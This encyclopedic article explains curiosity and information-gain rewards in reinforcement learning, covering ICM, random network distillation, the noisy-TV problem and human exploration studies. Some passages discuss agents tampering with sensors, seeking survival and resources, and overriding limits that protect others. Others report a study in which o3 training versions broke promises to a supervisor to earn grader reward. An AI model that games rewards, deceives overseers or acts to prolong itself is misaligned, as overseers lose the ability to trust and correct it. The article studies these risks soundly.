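# Artificial curiosity and information-gain rewards in learning agents

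## What it means to reward an agent for learning

Artificial curiosity is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. An ordinary program of this kind earns a numerical reward when it succeeds at a task someone set for it, such as winning a game or reaching a doorway. A curious program earns reward for learning, for being surprised, or for having many options open. Engineers mostly use such rewards for tasks at which a program acting at random would almost never succeed. Theorists use them to define idealized agents whose only goal is knowledge, and work out how such agents would behave.

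An agent rewarded for learning optimizes a measure of knowledge, and it can raise that measure in ways its designers didn't foresee, even though gathering knowledge sounds more harmless than gathering money or territory. Whether a drive to know behaves like any other goal when an agent pursues it hard enough depends largely on how the designer defines the reward.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

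At each time step, the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a single number, and then chooses an action. The action affects what the agent observes next. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Learning adjusts the policy to raise the return, the total reward the agent can expect over the future. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay.

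In the standard reinforcement learning diagram, the reward comes from a "critic" in the agent's environment. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, warns against reading the diagram too literally, because the "agent" is only the component that learns from reward and the "environment" is everything else, including the rest of the robot or brain. Singh, Barto and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, place the critic inside the animal's head. The framework therefore allows a critic that computes reward from the agent's own internal states.

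Many agents also contain a world model, which predicts the next observation given the agent's action. Simple agents can work without one. An agent can use its world model to plan, and a critic can turn the model's prediction errors (how far each prediction was from the actual observation) into reward.

Extrinsic reward is given for success at a task set from outside. Intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own learning, surprise or options. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, writes the total reward as a function of the two, in the simplest case their sum. "Intrinsic" does not mean "internal", though the two are often confused. A reward for recharging is extrinsic even if a sensor inside the robot reports the low battery, just as Schmidhuber counts relief from hunger and thirst as external reward.

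The line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is probably not very sharp in animals. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, take an evolutionary view and find no hard features that separate the two, only a continuum. The line is easier to draw for machines, because one can read the reward formula. More importantly, the learning algorithm does not distinguish between them, and Barto bases the whole approach on the premise that the same processes serve both. Because the optimizer is the same, there is some reason to expect a curiosity reward to behave like any other, and any special safety would have to come from the content of the reward.

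### Where the idea came from

In the 1950s Daniel Berlyne and other psychologists explained exploration by a motive of curiosity. They stressed novelty and drives that, unlike hunger, do not work by restoring a bodily balance. Jean Piaget described how children fit new experiences into existing schemas and revise the schemas when the fit fails. Schmidhuber judged these accounts too informal to build from. He developed his first curious agent in 1990. One neural network predicted the agent's sensory inputs, and a second network, which chose the actions, earned reward in proportion to the first one's errors. Pure noise produces errors forever, so in 1991 he switched the reward to improvements in prediction. A 1995 version rewarded the agent according to how much each observation changed the predictor's probabilities. Between 1997 and 2002 he built a pair of modules that bet against each other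 on the outcomes of small experiments.

Barto points to related work by others, namely Douglas Lenat's AM program of 1976, which used hand-written rules of "interestingness" to steer its search, and Richard Sutton's "exploration bonus" of 1991. In the 2000s, researchers, notably Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, took up rewards for learning progress in developmental robotics, which tries to have robots acquire skills in stages as infants do. In his history, Schmidhuber writes as a participant and argues hard about who came first, but he describes the early designs in detail. The early experiments showed that curiosity could help an agent collect external reward faster, though Schmidhuber concedes that one can always design an environment where it slows the agent down.

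### Four objects, and uncertainty in bits

Imagine an agent in a room with four objects:

- a screen that the agent knows will stay dark;
- a coin that the agent knows to be fair;
- a loaded coin, which lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent considers the two equally likely;
- a lamp that always obeys its switch, as the agent also knows.

The first two are based on two cases in Schmidhuber's overview, a dark room and a screen of white noise. He calls both boring because the room is perfectly predictable and the noise is perfectly unpredictable, so neither contains anything left to learn.

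Surprise and uncertainty can both be measured in bits. If the world model gave an observation probability *p*, the surprisal of that observation is −log₂ *p* bits. A certain outcome carries 0 bits, heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, and an outcome with probability 0.1 carries about 3.32 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal weighted by probability, which is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands one way nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, because the usual outcome carries 0.152 bits and the outcome that carries 3.32 bits is rare.

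On the first toss of the loaded coin, the agent averages over the two possibilities and forecasts heads with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Its expected surprisal is therefore 1 bit, the same as for the fair coin, but here the uncertainty has two parts. An observer who knew which way the coin was loaded would still face 0.469 bits per toss, so this part is irreducible, or "aleatoric". The other 0.531 bits come from the agent's ignorance and shrink as it learns, so they are reducible, or "epistemic". If the toss lands heads, the agent then puts probability 0.9 on the heads-loaded hypothesis, forecasts heads at 0.82, and has 0.211 reducible bits left in the next toss.

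| Object | Forecast for the next observation | Expected surprisal (bits) | Irreducible (bits) | Reducible (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark screen | dark, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | heads, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loaded coin, first toss | heads, 0.5 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Loaded coin, after one head | heads, 0.82 | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| Lamp | obeys the switch, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The split holds well beyond coins. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove it for any predictor that updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. The predictor's expected surprisal equals its expected information gain (how far the observation shifts beliefs about which world the agent is in) plus the entropy that would remain if the agent already knew which world it was in. A reward for surprisal therefore rewards the agent for this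 remaining entropy as well as for what it learns.

However, what counts as irreducible depends on the hypotheses the learner can entertain. As Schmidhuber points out, the digits of π look random to any simple statistical learner, yet a very short program generates all of them. A learner that cannot represent that program would wrongly treat the digits as irreducible, like flips of a fair coin. Partly for this reason, Schmidhuber prefers to measure compression progress, the number of bits an agent saves by finding a shorter description of its past.

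The lamp and the dark screen have identical rows in the table, but the agent can control what the lamp shows and can't control what the screen shows. None of the quantities in bits above reflect this difference. Empowerment, a reward for influence over future observations, measures only this kind of control.

### Knowing for its own sake

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves something else. Nearly any competent agent seeks information instrumentally, but this does not make it curious in the sense used here.

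The loaded coin shows that information can be worth nothing to an agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. Suppose the agent can win one dollar by calling a toss correctly, and may see practice tosses first. With no practice it wins half the time. After one practice toss it should call whichever face came up, and it wins 82% of the time, so the toss was worth 32 cents. If a second and final practice toss agrees with the first, the call stays the same. If it disagrees, the agent is back to guessing. Averaged over both cases, the chance of winning is still exactly 82%. The second toss therefore provides 0.211 bits of information about the coin but is worth nothing to an agent that cares only about the dollar. An agent with knowledge as its final goal would want the second toss even if there were no bet.

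An agent that seeks information as a means to another goal stops when the next fact would not change what it does, whereas one that seeks information for its own sake stops only when it has nothing left to learn. The designer's purpose can also differ from the agent's goal. An engineer who adds a curiosity bonus to a game-playing agent usually does so to improve its score, but in the agent's reward function the bonus counts in its own right.

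### A training reward is not yet a goal

Everything above treats reward as the thing the agent pursues. For theoretical agents, this is true by definition. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximizer (no computer can run it), always picks the action it predicts will lead to the most reward. This may not be true of a trained neural network. During training, reward is used to adjust the network so that some actions become more likely in some situations. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that this process doesn't require the network to end up pursuing reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red things exactly as strongly as it selects for earning reward.

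Experiments support the weaker form of this claim, that the acquired goal can differ from the rewarded one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the result. More varied training greatly reduced the problem in Langosco and colleagues' experiments, even when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. The training objective also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained to limit their worst expected shortfall from the best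 achievable score were more robust to the problem than agents trained on average reward.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to pursue an instrumental goal as if it were a final one. The agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce during training. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered every key before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys earned it no reward. An agent might come to seek information in the same way even if its designers never rewarded curiosity, but this experiment only concerns keys.

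An agent's preferences also depend on its training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents on one goal object or on two in succession, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new settings. The agents' preferences were fairly coherent, and attractions they acquired in the first stage persisted after the second. Brown and Young used no curiosity reward, but their finding gives reason to doubt that training a curious agent on a later task will erase its earlier preferences.

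Trained systems may still pursue reward. Turner confined the argument to a particular class of training methods and left open what happens when training starts from a language model already pretrained on text about graders and rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested that case on intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents with opposite claims about what the automated grader rewards, then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time. So reinforcement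 learning can push a model toward tracking what earns reward. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot determine whether the late version treated the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else.

Suppose a network trained with prediction error as its reward learns to walk into unexplored rooms. It may have learned to approach whatever it cannot predict, or only to approach open doors. Telling these apart requires a test in which they would lead to different behavior. A proof that an ideal maximizer of surprisal would toss the fair coin forever is little help in predicting what this network will do, and the proof would still hold if the network wandered away from the coin. Some agents fall in between, because they calculate the expected intrinsic reward of each available action as they run and take the action with the highest value. The reward is part of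 their decision rule, so the ideal analysis applies to them to the extent that their world model is accurate and their planning is good.

### Five questions for any such reward

The rewards in this field differ too much for a general verdict on "curiosity" to mean much, so it is more useful to ask the same questions about each one.

1. *Can an agent score highly on it without the knowledge its designers wanted?* A reward for surprisal pays a full bit for every toss of the fair coin, which teaches nothing. With a television full of static in place of the coin, this is the noisy-TV problem.
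2. *Does it give a reason to tamper with inputs?* Intrinsic rewards usually depend on what the agent observes, or on what its model makes of it. Altering the sensors might then pay better than looking at the world.
3. *Does it give a reason to seek survival and resources?* An agent that has stopped running learns nothing further. Schmidhuber notes that his own objective, total reward over the agent's remaining life, implicitly takes in the possibility of acting to lengthen that life.
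4. *Does it override limits set to protect others?* Breaking the lamp open might be informative. A reward for knowledge alone has no term for the lamp's owner.
5. *Does it run out?* The loaded coin holds exactly one bit about which way it is loaded, and a reward for learning that fact dries up once the agent is sure. The fair coin's surprisal never dries up. An agent whose reward has run out in one room may settle down, or it may go looking for another room, and which of these it does affects the answer to the third question.

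## Rewards for prediction error and novelty, and the noisy-TV problem

The simplest curiosity reward pays an agent for wrong predictions. At each step the agent has an observation *x*ₜ, takes an action *a*ₜ and receives the next observation *x*ₜ₊₁. Its reward is the surprisal of that next observation under its own world model:

*r*ₜ = −log *p*(*φ*(*x*ₜ₊₁) | *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *φ* is an encoder, a function that turns a raw observation, such as a screenful of pixels, into a shorter list of numbers called features. If *φ* leaves the observation unchanged, the model has to predict every pixel. Many world models output one best guess instead of a probability for every outcome, so *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses the squared distance between the guess and the actual features as the reward. This is the same as the reward based on probabilities,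 up to a scale and a constant, if the model treats its errors as following a bell curve of fixed width.

Suppose the agent looks at each of the four objects from the previous section a thousand times:

| Object | Long-run reward per look (bits) | Expected total over 1,000 looks (bits) | Bits learned about the object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark screen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
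| Loaded coin | 0.469 | 470 | 1 |
| Lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loaded coin gives a reward of 1 bit on the first toss and settles at 0.469 bits per toss once the agent knows which way it is loaded. Of the 470 bits it gives in total, one comes from the fact the agent had to learn and the rest come from noise. Squared error ranks the objects the same way. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the fair coin gives 0.25 per toss in the long run and the loaded coin gives 0.09. Since the fair coin never gives less reward than the loaded one, an agent that planned ahead on this reward would never have a reason to pick up the loaded coin, even though it is the only object in the room the agent can learn from.

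Engineers still use prediction error as a reward because many simulated worlds contain little randomness. In a deterministic world, a capable model's prediction errors come from limited experience and shrink as it gets more, so an agent rewarded for these errors ends up in places it has not been.

### Counting visits

An agent can also seek novelty without predicting anything. It counts its visits to each state and receives a bonus that shrinks with the count *n*, typically 1/*n* or 1/√*n*, on top of any extrinsic reward. With 1/√*n*, the bonus for looking at the dark screen is 1 on the first look and 0.1 on the hundredth. The fair coin has only two states, so its bonus also soon becomes small. After a hundred tosses, each face has come up about fifty times and the bonus is about 0.14. A screen of static can hold a counting agent much longer, because even a tiny screen of 100 pixels, each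 black or white, has about 10³⁰ possible pictures. The agent will practically never see the same one twice, so it gets the full bonus on every look.

Plain counting breaks down on ordinary images for the same reason, since almost every frame of a video game differs from the last by a few pixels. Marc Bellemare and colleagues addressed this in 2016 with pseudo-counts. Their program trains a density model, which assigns a probability to each image, and compares the probability of the current image before (*ρ*) and after (*ρ′*) the model trains on it once. If the model were simply counting, *ρ* would equal *N*/*n* and *ρ′* would equal (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *N* is the number of times this image has appeared among *n* images. Solving for *N* gives

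*N* = *ρ*(1 − *ρ′*) / (*ρ′* − *ρ*)

and the program treats this *N* as if it were a real count. An image whose probability rises from 0.0100 to 0.0198 behaves like one that has appeared once in a hundred frames. An image the agent has never seen can still have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles familiar ones. Whether static ever becomes familiar then depends on what the density model treats as similar.

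This method became known through its results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level, where even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that the pseudo-count program explored 15 rooms and reached a best score of 6,600, which other programs matched but did not exceed over the next two years.

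### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Predicting pixels has an obvious weakness. An agent that watches leaves move in a breeze will never predict where each leaf goes, so its errors stay high, although the leaves have no bearing on anything it does. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, sort the causes of change in an agent's observations into things the agent controls, things it can't control but that affect it (a car with another driver), and things that do neither (the leaves). A good encoder, they argue, should keep the first two and drop the third. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, tries to learn such an encoder in four steps:

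1. The encoder converts the observations before and after an action into features.
2. An inverse model takes both sets of features and guesses which action the agent took between them. Its mistakes train the encoder.
3. A forward model takes the earlier features and the action, and predicts the later features.
4. The agent's reward is the squared error of the forward model, times a constant.

The second step does the filtering. The leaves don't help identify which button the agent pressed, so representing them doesn't help the encoder, and anything it omits can't cause errors in the third step. But the filter may remove too much, since the other driver's car doesn't help identify the agent's last action either. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues list as a possible drawback that the features may omit important things the agent can't immediately affect.

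Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room maze built on the game *Doom*, with a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the ICM agent learned the route, but the same learning algorithm without curiosity never found the vest. At 350 steps, an agent that predicted raw pixels also failed, while ICM achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs (presumably two out of three, since they ran each method three times). When they covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise at the 270-step distance, ICM still scored perfectly, but the pixel-predicting agent, which had managed the task without noise, struggled.

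A prediction-error reward can run out while most of the world is still unexplored. Trained on curiosity alone, an ICM agent crossed about 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It stopped at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. Pathak and colleagues then moved the agent to the third level, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. When they continued training it there on curiosity alone, the distance fell to 97. The agent could not get past a hard spot and had already learned to predict everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its skills decayed.

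### Training on curiosity alone

The large-scale study by Burda and colleagues removed the extrinsic reward from 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of *Pong* and two mazes. The game score was used only to evaluate the agents afterwards. An agent with inverse-model features outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games. An agent that used a fixed random network as its encoder did so in 70%, which suggests that these games are visually simple. Agents that predicted pixels did badly in all environments. With a larger training run, the *Mario* agent reached 11 levels. In *Pong*, where the program controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

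Curiosity improved scores in so many games partly because of how people design games. In *Breakout*, each brick the ball knocks out leaves a more complicated pattern, so the hard-to-predict states are also the high-scoring ones. Burda and colleagues themselves note that designers use novelty to guide players. In a few games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than random play, either because the game lacked this guidance or because the agent explored badly. The 75% figure therefore reflects the design of the games as much as the value of curiosity, and we should not expect novelty and success to coincide as often in environments that weren't designed to entertain.

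Curiosity can also lead an agent to avoid death without any explicit reward for survival. Burda and colleagues hid the end-of-game signal from their agents, because an agent that sees it can score well in some games merely by lasting longer. Death was therefore an ordinary transition to the opening screen. The agents still learned to avoid it, because they had seen that screen many times and could predict it well, so they got more reward from staying alive. The same reward would have favored dying if a game over had led somewhere new.

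### Random network distillation

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (Burda et al., 2018) lists four reasons why a model may predict badly: it has seen few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks the information or capacity to predict the outcome, or training has failed to find the best available model. Only the first is a reason to explore. Random network distillation (RND) is designed to isolate this cause by using a prediction problem that has a definite answer.

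RND uses two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each observation *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*), which are arbitrary but always the same for the same observation. The predictor network is trained on the observations the agent collects to reproduce the target's output. The reward is the squared difference between the two outputs. It is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as similar ones accumulate, so it works like a soft visit count. On the fair coin, the predictor soon learns the target's outputs for the pictures of heads and tails, and the reward disappears.

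The method depends on the predictor being an imperfect learner. A perfect one would learn the target's weights and match its output on every possible input, so nothing new would earn a reward. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on images of zeros plus a varying number of images of another digit, and its error on fresh images of that digit fell only as the number of examples rose. In this test, a predictor trained in the ordinary way did not generalize well enough to eliminate the reward for novelty.

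Another change is that the agent estimates its future curiosity reward and its future game score separately, then adds the two estimates. The curiosity estimate continues past a game over, which encourages risky moves that might open a new room. The score estimate stops at a game over, because otherwise the agent could take an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat the cycle forever.

The table gives average final scores on four Atari games with rare rewards. "Next-frame error" is a bonus for failing to predict the features of the next observation, and "PPO" is the underlying learning algorithm run without a curiosity bonus.

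| | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Private Eye* | *Venture* | *Pitfall!* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 | −3 |
| Next-frame error | 400 | 33 | 1,712 | 0 |
| PPO alone | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 | 6,464 |

As far as its authors knew, RND was the first method to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal memory. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. It rarely finished the level, because the last room is behind two locked doors and the level has only four keys for six doors. To save enough keys, the agent must leave two easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them. The bonus was too small to encourage this, so the agent found the strategy only occasionally, by chance.

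Once the RND agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected the points it knew how to get, it often played with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved in and out between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in the agent's experience. Rarity can explain both this risk-taking and the *Breakout* agent's tendency to stay alive. A novelty reward has no term for safety, so whether it favors caution depends on where the rare observations are.

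Later programs have scored much higher. Agent57, which DeepMind presented in 2020, combined a short-term novelty bonus with one built on RND and exceeded the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. RND also became a standard component, and *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) still uses it for exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In a more recent comparison of how much experience agents need, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) reports that a reward for learning progress produced a meaningful score in that game within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

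### The noisy television

In the table above, the agent rewarded for next-frame error scored 400 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, far below the 2,497 of an agent with no curiosity reward. By the end of training it was stepping back and forth between two rooms. The experimenters had used "sticky actions", a common setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so that a program can't just memorize a winning sequence. Near a doorway, this randomness decides which room the agent lands in on the next step. The two rooms look entirely different, so learning can't remove the prediction error, and the agent kept earning reward by crossing between them.

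An agent rewarded for prediction error seeks out the most random outcomes it can reach once its world model is perfect, because only irreducible uncertainty still produces reward. Elmoznino and colleagues trace this noisy-TV problem back to Schmidhuber's 1991 work. The agent can behave the same way in a world without true randomness if its model is too small or lacks information about a hidden cause.

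Burda and colleagues saw no sign of the noisy-TV problem in the games of their large-scale study, so they tested for it in a maze of nine rooms with a goal in the last. Without a television in the maze, curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without curiosity never found it. The researchers then added a screen and an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning with both random features and inverse-model features. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training, so the television did not always stop them permanently. However, these agents also earned reward at the goal, and an agent with curiosity as its only reward would have had less reason to leave the television.

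Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) call this "couch-potato" behavior in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, and they found a case that nobody had designed. They trained ICM agents in randomly generated 3D mazes with the standard actions, which include firing a gun. The agents learned to fire until they ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the picture in ways that were hard to predict. In the version with no goal to find, the ICM agent covered an area of 72 on a grid-based measure, against 191 for an agent that received no reward. Removing the gun barely helped (87 against 217). The agent then tended to get stuck near richly textured walls, probably because a small movement at close range changes the whole view. Savinov and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, which is a reason for some suspicion, but they first checked that their copy of ICM reproduced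 its published results.

ICM's encoder had coped well with white noise over 40% of the view, but the TV is different because the agent causes its noise. Hou and colleagues call this "action-triggered noise", as distinct from "state noise", which is present whatever the agent does. The inverse model ignores a patch of static because it contains no information about the agent's last action. But if one picture on the screen has just replaced another, the agent must have pressed the channel button, and the most direct way to detect this is to compare the two pictures. The encoder therefore has reason to represent what is on the screen. The forward model then has to predict the features of the next picture from the button press, which is impossible because the agent has no control over what appears. The inverse model doesn't exclude these features because it tests only for control over whether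 the screen changes.

Hou and colleagues measured the effect of noise that an agent can switch on, using a simulation of a car in a valley. Switching on the noise froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. An agent with inverse-model features visited 90.9% of the possible combinations of position and speed without the noise control and 12.8% with it, the steepest fall of the seven methods they compared.

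Noise outside the agent's control can also get through ICM's filter. In *A target-driven visual navigation method based on intrinsic motivation exploration*, a television showed a new random image at every step, regardless of what the agent did, and ICM still lost more performance than the method it was compared with. This conflicts with the result of Pathak and colleagues, who found that ICM coped well with white noise, but their patch of noise stayed in place, while this television changed position between episodes. Training seems to encourage ICM to ignore such noise without guaranteeing that it will, so the filter can fail in harder settings.

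### Repairs that estimate what is learnable

Savinov and colleagues proposed a fix that doesn't rely on prediction. Their agent keeps a memory of what it has seen in the current episode, and it earns a bonus only when a separate network estimates that the present observation is more than a few steps away from everything in that memory. A new television channel is always one button press away from the last, so it should earn nothing. In the hardest of the goal-finding mazes, where doors made the routes longer, this method earned an average reward of 8.5, and a version that kept retraining the network earned 19.8, compared with 2.7 for ICM. The method works only if the network estimates distances correctly, which is difficult with an endless supply of unfamiliar images. Hou and colleagues found that a later method, which also scores novelty by distance in time, still favored random transitions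 over predictable ones.

A more direct approach is to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately and reward only the reducible kind. One way uses an ensemble, a group of world models that start from different random weights and train on the same experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

*r*ₜ = Varᵢ[*f*ᵢ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]

where *f*ᵢ is the prediction of the *i*-th model. In a region the agent has never visited, nothing forces the models to agree, and the reward is high. After many tosses of the fair coin they all predict 0.5. Each is still wrong by half on every toss, but they are wrong together, so the variance is zero. For the loaded coin they converge on 0.9 or 0.1, and the reward ends when the learning does.

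Another method uses a single model that also predicts the size of its own errors. In the Aleatoric Mapping Agent (AMA), by Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2022), the reward is the squared error minus a multiple of the variance the model predicts. For the fair coin, the expected squared error and the true variance are both 0.25, so the average reward is zero when the multiple is one.

Both calculations assume that the models have finished learning about the noise. Until then, an ensemble's members disagree about the average channel on a television just as they disagree about an unexplored room, and an agent can't yet subtract a variance it has not learned. Hou and colleagues showed this on a small scale with images of digits, where one kind of transition always led to the same picture and another to a random one. AMA needed about 400 training steps before its reward for the random transition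 fell to zero, and on the way there it paid more for the random transition than for the fixed one. In the car simulation, the results were as follows:

| Reward | States visited, no noise (%) | States visited, noise control (%) | Relative drop (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| Noise estimate (AMA) | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0 |
| Inverse-model features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9 |

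RND can still fail on the noisy-TV problem, even though its prediction problem contains no randomness. The target network always gives the same output for the same image, but a source of noise can keep supplying images that the predictor has never seen. The predictor can learn the outputs for both faces of a coin, so coin flips stop earning a reward, but a television with enough channels can keep the prediction error high.

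These figures come from five runs per method, by researchers who were proposing a competing method. Their own method, which rewards learning progress, dropped by only 12.4%. Under noise, agents using it visited 67.0% of states, compared with 61.0% for the ensemble. The spread between the learning-progress runs was larger than that gap, so the ensemble did fairly well in the comparison. The ensemble's main drawback is the computation it needs, since every extra model has to train on all the data.

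Disagreement can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving the agent no reward for observing something that a better model could learn. This happens when every model in the ensemble lacks the capacity to represent a pattern, such as the program that generates the digits of π, so they all settle on the same average prediction. Disagreement measures only what the ensemble's own members could still learn from more data.

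Simple prediction error still drew an agent toward noise in a recent experiment. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) describes an agent whose only task was to choose which of four groups of images to study. The groups' labels were 0%, 50%, 67% or 75% random, and when the agent was rewarded for prediction error, it favored the noisiest group.

### People in an environment with a random region

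Researchers long assumed that people are immune to the noisy-TV problem, since people rarely watch static. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the problem in which people could act. Their environment had 61 states, each shown to participants as an image with three disks below it. Clicking a disk led to another image. Six states formed a path to the goals, two were traps that led back to the start, and three were goals worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs.

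The other 50 states served as the noisy television. From the fourth state on the path, one disk led at random to any of these 50. In each of them, two of the three disks led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the path. Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals and what each was worth, but not the layout or whether it contained any randomness.

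The experimenters set up the task so that practically everyone would reach the same goal every time, with a chance of around one in a hundred million of ending up at either of the other two. They randomly assigned each participant a value of 2, 3 or 4 francs for that goal. They recruited 63 people and analyzed 57: 21 in the 2-franc group, 19 in the 3-franc group and 17 in the 4-franc group. After the first success, people in the 2-franc group had good reason to look for a better goal, while those in the 4-franc group had already found the best one and would only waste time by looking further.

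During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps and spent more and more time in the random region. In later searches, people whose goal was worth less searched for longer and spent a larger share of that time in the region. The 2-franc group searched for about as long in the last round as in the second. Some members of the 4-franc group also kept visiting the region, although they had nothing to gain from it.

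Poor memory does not explain why the participants took detours on the way to the money. When they drew a map at the end, at least 75% of them got each link on the main path right, and 30 of the 57 reconstructed the whole path.

To find out what drew people in, Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four learning programs to their choices. The programs differed only in their intrinsic reward, which was novelty (how rarely a state has come up), surprise, information gain or nothing. Novelty fitted best in all three groups, followed by information gain. The novelty program predicted over 40% of individual choices in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. Novelty would produce this pattern because visits to the region are spread over 50 images, so each image stays rarer than the few on the path, even for a person who knows that nothing connects the 50 images. A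 program rewarded for information gain would stop favouring the region once it had learned that the region was random.

It is less clear whether the participants behaved irrationally. The experimenters acknowledge that it made sense for the 2-franc group to keep searching for a better goal, but they argue that people over-explored the one part of the environment that could teach them little. Participants lost only time by taking a detour, and they were volunteers who had answered advertisements on a university campus. The fitted programs have about 30 parameters each, and the experimenters describe them as summaries of the data more than as theories of how people think. The random region also differed from static because it showed distinct images and let participants choose to keep clicking. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare it to endless scrolling on social media.

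An earlier experiment by the same group, *Novelty is not surprise*, found that novelty explained people's exploration better than surprise or uncertainty did in an environment with traps and a hidden goal. Hou and colleagues, however, cite neuroscience findings that people monitor their own learning progress when they explore. These findings can be compatible because the tasks differ. Someone looking for a hidden reward does well to try places they have rarely been, but *Novelty is not surprise* points out that someone asked to draw the most accurate map might do better to go where they are most uncertain.

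## Rewards for information gain

An agent rewarded for information gain earns something only when an observation changes its beliefs. To compute the reward, the agent needs a list of hypotheses about the world and a probability for each. Let *p*(*θ*) be its probability for hypothesis *θ* before an observation *x* (the prior), and *p*(*θ* | *x*) the probability that Bayes' rule gives afterwards (the posterior). The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior:

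*g*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*θ* | *x*) log₂ [*p*(*θ* | *x*) / *p*(*θ*)]

where the sum runs over all hypotheses. The gain is zero if every probability stays the same and positive otherwise.

The agent starts by assigning probability 0.5 to each way the loaded coin could be loaded. A first toss of heads changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, so the gain is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits. By symmetry, tails gives the same gain. The agent already knows how the fair coin and the lamp behave, so observing either one can't change its beliefs, and the gain is zero.

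Before acting, the agent can only calculate an expected gain, which is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the observation. There are two equivalent ways to write it:

E[*g*] = H(*θ*) − E[H(*θ* | *x*)] = H(*x*) − E[H(*x* | *θ*)]

Expected information gain can be calculated as the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about the hypotheses, or as the entropy of its forecast minus the irreducible part. The second calculation gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits for the first toss of the loaded coin and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the fair coin.

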